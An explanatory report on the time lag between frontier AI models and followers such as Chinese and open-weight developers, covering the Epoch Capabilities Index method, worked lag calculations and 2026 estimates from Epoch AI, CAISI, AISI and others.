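# The lag between leading and following AI systems, and whether it will last

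## What does it mean for one AI system to lag behind another?

One AI system lags behind another when it reaches the same level of ability later. The systems here are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and now also write software and do research. The most capable model at a given date is the frontier, and a developer that reaches the same level later is a follower. The follower's lag is the time since the frontier first reached the follower's current level. The score gap is the difference in measured ability between leader and follower on the same day. The score gap can change while the lag stays the same, as happened in April 2026, when a score gap grew by more than a quarter in three days.

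### Who leads and who follows

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that scores models on a common scale. The leading companies are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the lead changes often. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. All three companies released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

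Which AI system leads depends on the test. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index of the firm Artificial Analysis with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The same month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance.

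"Frontier" normally means the best model the public can use, which leaves out models that companies keep to themselves. A company can also release one version of a model to the public and restrict another. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying system, with Fable open to everyone and Mythos reserved for approved organisations.

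Most of the attention paid to followers goes to Chinese companies, both giants (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance) and start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai). They work with far less computing power, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American total at roughly 16 times the Chinese one.

Open-weight developers are a second kind of follower. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model is available only through its developer or others the developer authorises. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* names Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, as the first open model to approach the frontier.

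Chinese models and open-weight models are overlapping but different groups. People often treat them as one because most leading Chinese companies release the weights of their best models. But Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max, its flagship in November 2026, only as a closed service, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 are American and open. China's lag behind the United States is therefore a different measurement from open models' lag behind closed ones, even when the same Moonshot model sets both figures.

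People who run a model on their own machine, with a consumer graphics card, are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for such a card lag the frontier by a year or less.

Explanations of these lags often refer to compute, the amount of calculation a developer uses. Training compute is used for a model's final training, and research compute for the experiments that come before it. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it marks as speculative, and that of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as much. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it.

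Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it further trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama on answers from its own R1 model and published the result as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Distilling a rival's closed model works the same way but is much more contentious.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Finding when the frontier first reached a given level requires a scale that works across years. A single benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score) rarely works for that long, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. Scores near either end barely distinguish one model from another. Developers also run different benchmarks, so two models may have no test in common.

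The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round both problems. It merges 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The technique comes from educational testing, where item response theory lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the core of it as one equation:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

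*C* is the capability of the model, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. A more capable model should score above 50% and a less capable one below.

The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that midpoint. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. On WeirdML, which tests models on writing machine-learning code for unusual problems, raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more points of capability. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, it takes 13. ARC-AGI therefore distinguishes models of nearly equal capability more precisely than WeirdML does, but over a narrower range.

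Nobody knows *C*, *D* or *α* in advance. The only input is a table of models' benchmark scores, and a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce it. A benchmark is rated as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model is rated as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks.

This looks circular, but the overlaps pin the values down. Suppose models A and B both took one test, and B and C both took another. B's two results show how the tests compare in difficulty, and A and C then land on the same scale although they never met. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* lists this kind of comparison among the index's main advantages. (Item response theory proper works with single questions. The ECI uses a model's overall score on each benchmark, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, claims only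 a method "similar in spirit". Google DeepMind, one of the companies the index ranks, paid for that paper, and members of its safety team worked on it.)

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, and scores other models relative to these two. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores. When the index started, Epoch AI noted that a difference of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model could complete with a 50% success rate.

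Scores also shift a little whenever new results come in, because all the values are fitted together. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) scores 145.1 in Epoch AI's table of May 2026 and 144.6 in a later one. The index also compresses everything into one number, so a model that is excellent in one narrow field can score low.

### A worked example

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026. The rows below come from the May 2026 table by Epoch AI.

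| Model | Released | Access | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | closed | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | closed | 150.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | closed | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | closed | 157.7 |
| **Kimi K2.6** | **20 April 2026** | **open-weight** | **151.6** |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | closed | 159.4 |

Kimi K2.6's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model to score above its 151.6. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro scored lower. Gemini 3 Pro was the first to score higher, and it came out on 18 November 2025, 153 days before Kimi K2.6, so the lag is five months.

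For the score gap, take the best closed model on the day of Kimi's release. That was GPT-5.4 Pro, and the gap was 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap widened to nearly 8. The lag at Kimi's release was still 153 days, because it depends on when the frontier passed 151.6, and nothing that happens at the top afterwards can change that date. (Someone who keeps the clock running would add three days. Counted that way, a lag grows by a day every day until a better follower appears, and then it drops.)

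A score gap can be converted into time by dividing it by the frontier's average rate of improvement, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, six points equal a little over five months, close to the lag found directly. Three days later the gap was 8 points, or more than six and a half months, though Kimi had not changed. The conversion is therefore only as good as the assumption that the frontier improves at a steady rate.

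The frontier climbs in steps, one release at a time, and Kimi K2.6 sits between two of them. On these figures, it had not quite matched Gemini 3 Pro, and the last frontier model it had clearly passed was GPT-5 Pro. Counting from GPT-5 Pro's release gives a lag of 195 days. This answer and the earlier one are both defensible readings of the same six rows.

The scores are also estimates. The confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the low end were right, GPT-5 would already have passed Kimi's level by August 2025, and the lag would be eight months or more. If the high end were right, Kimi would have beaten every closed model in the table on the day it came out, and its lag would be zero, at least until GPT-5.5 Pro passed it by less than a tenth of a point.

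That range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because much of the error is common to all models. The interval for GPT-5.4 Pro, from 155.1 to 165.4, also extends much further above its score than below it, so a reading of the data that raises Kimi's score tends to raise its rivals' scores too. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag allows for this by randomly resampling the benchmark results many times and comparing the two models within each sample. Still, the lag for one model on one date is uncertain, and a claim that a release has cut it from five months to four deserves little weight until results from other models and other tests support it.

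### Looking back and looking forward

The lag discussed so far is backward-looking. It measures how long ago the leader reached the level that the follower has just reached. A separate question is how long the follower will take to match what the leader has today. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes the two and notes that people who talk about "the gap" usually mean the backward-looking one.

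A backward-looking lag is the time between two past dates, so it can be measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reported that, on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177 days behind. A forward-looking lag ends with a release that has not happened yet, so anyone who quotes one is forecasting and has to assume something about the follower's future compute, staff and methods.

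If the leader and follower improved along parallel straight lines, the backward-looking and forward-looking lags would be equal. They differ when the leader has just jumped ahead or is improving faster. For example, scaling01 estimated a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, based on a preliminary ECI of 155.5. For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 projected when followers would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and opened only to selected organisations. Moonshot's own trend line reached that level in late December 2026, 8.6 months after the Mythos announcement. The line for all Chinese developers reached it in March 2027, after 11 months, with a 90% band from 8.7 to 14.4 months.

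The forward figures have weaker support. Mythos Preview had no ECI score, so scaling01 used an estimate of 161, derived from Anthropic's own variant of the index. Mythos was also a restricted model, and the backward-looking figure does not depend on it. Part of the difference between five months and eleven therefore comes from different definitions of the frontier.

A forward-looking lag can be measured in hindsight. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. On the May 2026 figures, Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model to exceed that score, 256 days later. Measured forward from GPT-5's release, the lag was therefore more than eight months, although measured backward from Kimi K2.6 it was only five.

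### Why a few months matter

The most concrete reason is security. While a dangerous ability exists only in a closed model, the developer can watch how people use it and cut off those who abuse it. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, nobody can recall the copies. Defenders have the months in between to find and repair weaknesses, and they are already using up that time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. The forward-looking lag is the relevant one for security because it measures how long it will take for today's most worrying ability to become available to anyone.

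Governments care about the lag as a lead in a contest. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counts. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, starts from a similar premise but concludes that democracies can slow their AI development for safety's sake, though by no more than their lead. Both arguments require a number, and it is not obvious that anyone has settled on one. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the policy researcher Zilan Qian recounts asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer from any of them.

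The lag limits how long a developer can be the only one selling a new ability. During that time it can charge a high price, and it has to recover the cost of building the model before others offer the same ability for less. TecAdmin lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max at $4.50. Whether customers will pay about nine times as much depends on how many of their tasks a model that lags behind can already handle.

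## How far behind have followers been?

Followers needed almost two years to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 and about 16 months to match GPT-4. Since early 2025, most measurements of the lag have fallen between three and eight months, depending on the follower and what counts as catching up.

### From GPT-3 to DeepSeek-R1

GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, appeared in May 2020. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier traced what other developers did next. DeepMind, a British company owned by Google, had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. Meta did not complete the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, OPT-175B, until May 2022, 23 months after the original. The only other attempt Cottier knew of, by the research collective EleutherAI, had not succeeded.

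Gopher was no use to anyone outside DeepMind, which finished it in December 2020 but published nothing about it until the following year. Cottier estimates that the paper could have come out nine months sooner. Meta shared OPT-175B's weights, but only with researchers whose applications it approved. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, Cottier was still 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download immediately.

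In Rethink Priorities' case studies, limited access to computing power held followers back most, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train models of that size. DeepMind and Google had plenty of computing power and skilled people. Cottier thinks they were slower than they could have been because they had not realised how useful a model like GPT-3 would be.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months later, according to a 2024 Epoch AI report led by Cottier. He told TIME that the best open models were then about a year behind. When Epoch AI later built the ECI, it found that DeepSeek-V2 had matched GPT-4 about 14 months after its release. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 126, which Epoch AI treats as a tie.

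A follower can take more than a year to match a leading model and still catch up with the frontier if the leader makes little progress in that time. Meta took 16 months to match GPT-4, which it did with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Closed models had barely improved on GPT-4 in the meantime because OpenAI had spent the period making it cheaper and faster, according to SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was only a month old, so Meta had almost no lag left.

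The standstill ended on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The full o1 came out in December. Epoch AI found that it scored 20 percentage points higher than Microsoft's Phi-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 29 points higher on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Phi-4 was the best downloadable model on both tests at the time.

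DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview and about one month after the full o1. R1 still trailed on two measures, although share prices fell sharply and many people concluded that China had caught up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses the WeirdML coding test, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it did not fully catch up. SemiAnalysis put R1 12 points behind on its mix of tests, and found that the updated version released on 28 May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview, closed the gap.

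The ECI gives a similar result. In Epoch AI's table of May 2026, the updated R1 scores 142.2 and o1 scores 142.8. The first open-weight model to score clearly higher than o1 was a new version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released in July 2025, seven months after the full o1. Matching o1's quality therefore took about twice as long as the four months it took to produce a rival of the same kind.

### Epoch AI's averages

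Epoch AI has twice calculated an average lag for open-weight models. For January 2023 to October 2025, it found a lag of 3.5 months, which it reports as about three, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It plotted the best closed and best open-weight scores over time, then averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines over the range of scores that both covered. The average vertical distance, the score gap, was 7 points.

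The second estimate covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. This time Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than that model. The lag averaged four months and the score gap 8 points.

Those two results seem inconsistent. The frontier advances 14 to 15 ECI points a year, so 8 points equal 6.4 to 6.9 months of progress, well over four.

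The explanation is that Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier frontier model once the frontier model is "not significantly better". This means the open-weight model only has to score higher in 5% of resamples of the benchmark results, so it can count as caught up even if it scores lower in the other 95%. The score gap includes no such allowance, because it is the difference between the two best estimates.

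The allowance can cut Kimi K2.6's lag by more than half. By the strict count, which starts with Gemini 3 Pro, the lag was 153 days. If Kimi wins 5% of the resamples against Gemini, the count starts on 11 December, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models took the lead, and the lag drops to 130 days. If it also wins 5% against GPT-5.2 Pro, the count starts on 5 February 2026 and the lag is 74 days.

Epoch AI also ran the calculation with a stricter rule that requires the follower's best estimate to be higher than the leader's, which raises the average from four months to six. Most of the mismatch then disappears, and the rest is within the uncertainty of the score gap, which has a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. Four months is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a best guess, and six months is the better figure to compare with a gap of 8 points.

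The rise from three months to four is also weaker evidence of a widening gap than it looks. Both estimates allow for ties, but the earlier one weights every point on the scale equally, while the later one weights every day equally. Four months is also well within the earlier estimate's interval. In October 2025, several new open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, did not yet have enough results for a score, so Epoch AI warned that the gap then probably looked larger than it was.

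### Chinese models and home computers

Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, according to a separate calculation by Epoch AI. The shortest lag was four months and the longest was 14, which is also how long DeepSeek-V2 took to match GPT-4.

The Chinese average of seven months is twice the open-weight average for nearly the same years, even though Chinese companies now make most of the leading open-weight models. Meta accounts for part of the difference. In July 2024 its Llama 3.1 405B brought open-weight models level with the frontier, while Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released the month before, scored more than two points lower. The Chinese and open-weight lags have since converged, as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot took the open-weight record. The strict open-weight figure for 2026 is six months, close to the Chinese average. In July 2026 scaling01 obtained a similar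 figure, 6.1 months, by fitting one trend line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones.

Epoch AI's latest estimate for models that run on a single consumer graphics card, from August 2025, is that they trail the leading models by a year or less. Tom's Hardware reports that in late November 2026, two small models of the kind people can often run at home, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, each scored 20 points on the Artificial Analysis index, 45 fewer than the best closed model.

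### Turnover at the top

The leading companies also spend much of their time following, though they trail by less. The top place on the ECI changed hands 17 times between late February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus edged past GPT-4, and June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro. This count uses the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's tables and scaling01's score of 160 for Fable 5. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. In February and early March 2026, two consecutive leaders, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lasted only two weeks each.

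In six of the 17 cases, one OpenAI model replaced another, as when GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. In the other 11, the lead passed to a different company, going to OpenAI five times, Google three times and Anthropic three times. The exact count is uncertain because some of the new leaders won by less than a point.

Faster releases are one reason for the short stays at the top. SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). It found that the leading companies released a model every 213 days on average in the first era, 120 days in the second and 51 days in the third. By the time an open-weight model catches up with a frontier model, the top place has typically changed hands two or three times.

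A company can be behind on the general index and still lead at the tasks its customers care about most. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored 149.9, no higher than GPT-5 had in August. But according to SemiAnalysis, most experts date the start of the agentic era to Opus 4.5, because it was so reliable at long tasks.

### From Kimi K3 to November 2026

In July 2026, the lag seemed for a few weeks to have nearly disappeared. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July, and it entered the Artificial Analysis index in third place, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, but below Fable 5, which was 37 days old, so scaling01 estimated the lag on this index at 1.2 to 1.6 months.

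In the same analysis, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. Kimi K3 was strongest at coding and agentic work, which make up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

By mid-September Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth place, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released better models. A model's rank depends on how many competitors have released new models as well as on how far ahead they are.

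The gap was wider still in late November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also scored higher than Kimi. But Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, and Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up. Part of the 18-point gap may come from the new tests, so it isn't directly comparable with the July standings.

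Raschka gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a lag of 93 days on 3 December, which would mean that the closed frontier had passed its level around the start of September. The "up to nine months" in Tom's Hardware's report is an estimate of how far behind Chinese models could fall if chip controls and defences against distillation hold them back further.

### Is the lag getting shorter?

Where a row in the table names a leading model, the lag is the time between that model's release and the follower's. The other rows give averages or the follower's distance from the frontier at the time.

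| Date | Follower | Compared with | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Gopher (private) | GPT-3 | 7 months | Rethink Priorities |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | GPT-3 | 23 months | Rethink Priorities |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | GPT-4 | 14 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | 16 months | TIME |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | o1-preview | 8.5 months | SemiAnalysis |
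| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B (updated) | o1 | 7 months | Epoch AI's scores |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5 | 8 months | Epoch AI's scores |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 months | SemiAnalysis |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | SemiAnalysis |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Best open-weight model | Frontier, ECI | 3.5 months on average | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model | Frontier, ECI | 4 months on average (6 by the strict rule) | Epoch AI |
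| Since 2023 | Best Chinese model | Frontier, ECI | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| August 2025 | Models for a consumer graphics card | Frontier | 12 months or less | Epoch AI |
| February 2024 to June 2026 | Successive leaders | Each other, ECI | 7 weeks (median stay at the top) | Epoch AI's scores |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Frontier, Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
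| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Frontier, preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Late November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis | Score gap of 18 points | Tom's Hardware |
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Closed frontier | 3 months | Raschka |

The time needed to match a landmark model fell from nearly two years for GPT-3 to seven or eight months for o1, but has shown no clear trend since. Open-weight developers took about as long to pass GPT-5 as they did to pass o1.

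SemiAnalysis disagrees, and argues that the catch-up time has halved with each of its three eras. Its figure for the latest era is 4.8 months, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6. But GPT-5.2, which came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5, did better on SemiAnalysis' own tests, and no open-weight model matched it for six months. Measured from GPT-5.2, the lag fell by less than a third, from 8.5 months in the previous era to six. With only three eras, the choice of one starting model determines whether the lag appears to halve.

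Lags also vary widely from one release to the next. By the strict calculation used for Kimi K2.6, three earlier record-setting open-weight models in Epoch AI's table lagged by 162 days (the updated R1, May 2025), 100 days (Qwen3-235B, July 2025) and 229 days (DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025). Kimi K2.6's lag of 153 days is near the middle of that range.

Such swings help explain why two careful estimates can seem to conflict. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb found that the lag on the Artificial Analysis index was widest, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek-V3 was released in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, puts the smallest gap around the release of R1 in January 2025, less than four weeks later. The two sources used different tests, but a large jump by one follower can also shorten a long lag immediately.

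The best evidence for a shrinking lag comes from the Artificial Analysis index before its method changed. On that index, yaroslavvb found lags of 2 to 3.5 months by mid-2026, and Kimi K3 then did even better. In July, scaling01's trend lines showed Chinese models overtaking American ones on the index in late 2027, but the equivalent lines for the ECI never crossed.

Much of that progress was in coding. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a company blog post, splits Artificial Analysis' data into 18 measures and calculates the open-weight lag on each. The lag on the coding index fell from 15 months to one or two. It grew moderately on most of the others, and the average across all 18 stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in general capability since early 2025 therefore seems to have fluctuated around four to six months rather than steadily narrowed. The wider spread of November 2026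 could be the start of a change, but a few weeks of scores on a revised index are not enough to tell.

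## Why do estimates of the lag range from three months to nine?

Estimates of the lag differ mainly because they are based on tests of different abilities. Followers are close to the frontier on high-school mathematics and science questions, but much further behind on long or unfamiliar tasks. Estimates for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, range from two months to eight.

### The estimates of 2026

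The eight-month figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks used questions that are not public. CAISI concluded that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results placed the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. In July CAISI tested a newer Chinese model and found it similar to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

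The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, looked only at cyber ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, and simulated networks, where a model must complete a long chain of steps unaided. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on the narrow tasks and a model nearly seven months older on the networks. AISI's internal tests had given lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

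Epoch AI has a separate index, the Cyber ECI, which applies a version of the ECI method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached on this index six to seven months earlier. A study by the firm Lyptus Research put the lag for open models at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

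Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial data company, measured the gap in scores instead. Its analyst Robert Lea put the best Chinese model 3% behind in October, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

| Source | Follower | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | 2 months |
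| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks, five domains | 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated networks | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks, four domains | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks only | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
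| The Decoder | Open models | 291 cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| The Business Times | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | LiveBench | Score 3% lower |

### Where DeepSeek V4 Pro falls behind

CAISI published the scores behind its estimate, in percent:

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | High-school mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
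| SMT 2025 | High-school mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 | High-school mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Security challenges | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
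| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 88% on the first six benchmarks and Opus 4.6 averages 87%. On the last three, DeepSeek averages 41% and Opus averages 56%. Anyone who ran only the first six would conclude that DeepSeek was at most two months behind.

PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are the two held-out tests, which suggests that followers' scores on public tests are inflated. A public benchmark's questions can end up in a model's training data. A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without copying its questions. According to SemiAnalysis, the usual method is to train the model on practice tasks that closely mimic the benchmark's. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' own mix of tests, but the firm's staff prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better tools and largely to the difference between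 benchmarks and real work.

Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because CTF-Archive-Diamond is public and DeepSeek trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points there too. (DeepSeek's score is an estimate, since CAISI ran only part of the test on it.) The same pattern appeared in an earlier evaluation, in November 2025, when CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on well-known benchmarks. The model came within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and beat it on SMT 2025, but scored 40% to GPT-5's 73.5% on the security benchmark Cybench.

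Cybench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench all require many steps with software tools, and small differences in reliability compound over such tasks. If one mistake ends the attempt, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 32-step task 72% of the time, while one that manages 97% finishes it only 38% of the time. AISI's main simulated network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. This compounding could explain why GLM-5.2 is four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks and nearly seven on its networks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, because it has few networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks security skill or because it can't sustain a long task. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't fit this explanation, since its puzzles are short and DeepSeek still does badly on them. Tuning and task length are probably each part of the explanation.

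Followers also choose what to be good at. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested long documents, cybersecurity or very difficult mathematics. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai gets competitive scores partly by concentrating on the most valuable uses and leaving out images. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may make a model's abilities even more uneven.

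Kimi K3's results varied widely between tests. It led Arena's ranking for front-end web coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took its title from results like that one. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind in cyber ability. On the 32-step network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real software flaws, it never reached the highest level, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. The institutes did not estimate the lag in months. Their overall cyber estimate for Kimi K3 has a wide margin of error because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

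### Does CAISI's method exaggerate the lag?

CAISI combines its results with almost the same equation as the ECI, but it applies the equation to single questions and leaves out the slope, so it assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. On the resulting scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so DeepSeek would be expected to solve about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving.

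Random error explains little of this range. The 95% interval for DeepSeek's score is plus or minus 28 points. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, as CAISI's comparison implies, the frontier gained roughly 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, so 28 points correspond to less than a month of progress.

The choice of tests matters much more. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. But it gives each of the five domains equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, so that one benchmark counts for as much as the three in mathematics together. DeepSeek trails Opus 4.6 by 4.8 points in a plain average of the nine scores, and by 7.7 when the domains count equally. CAISI's weighting is still more sensible, because a plain average gives a third of the weight to high-school mathematics that nearly every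 leading model can do.

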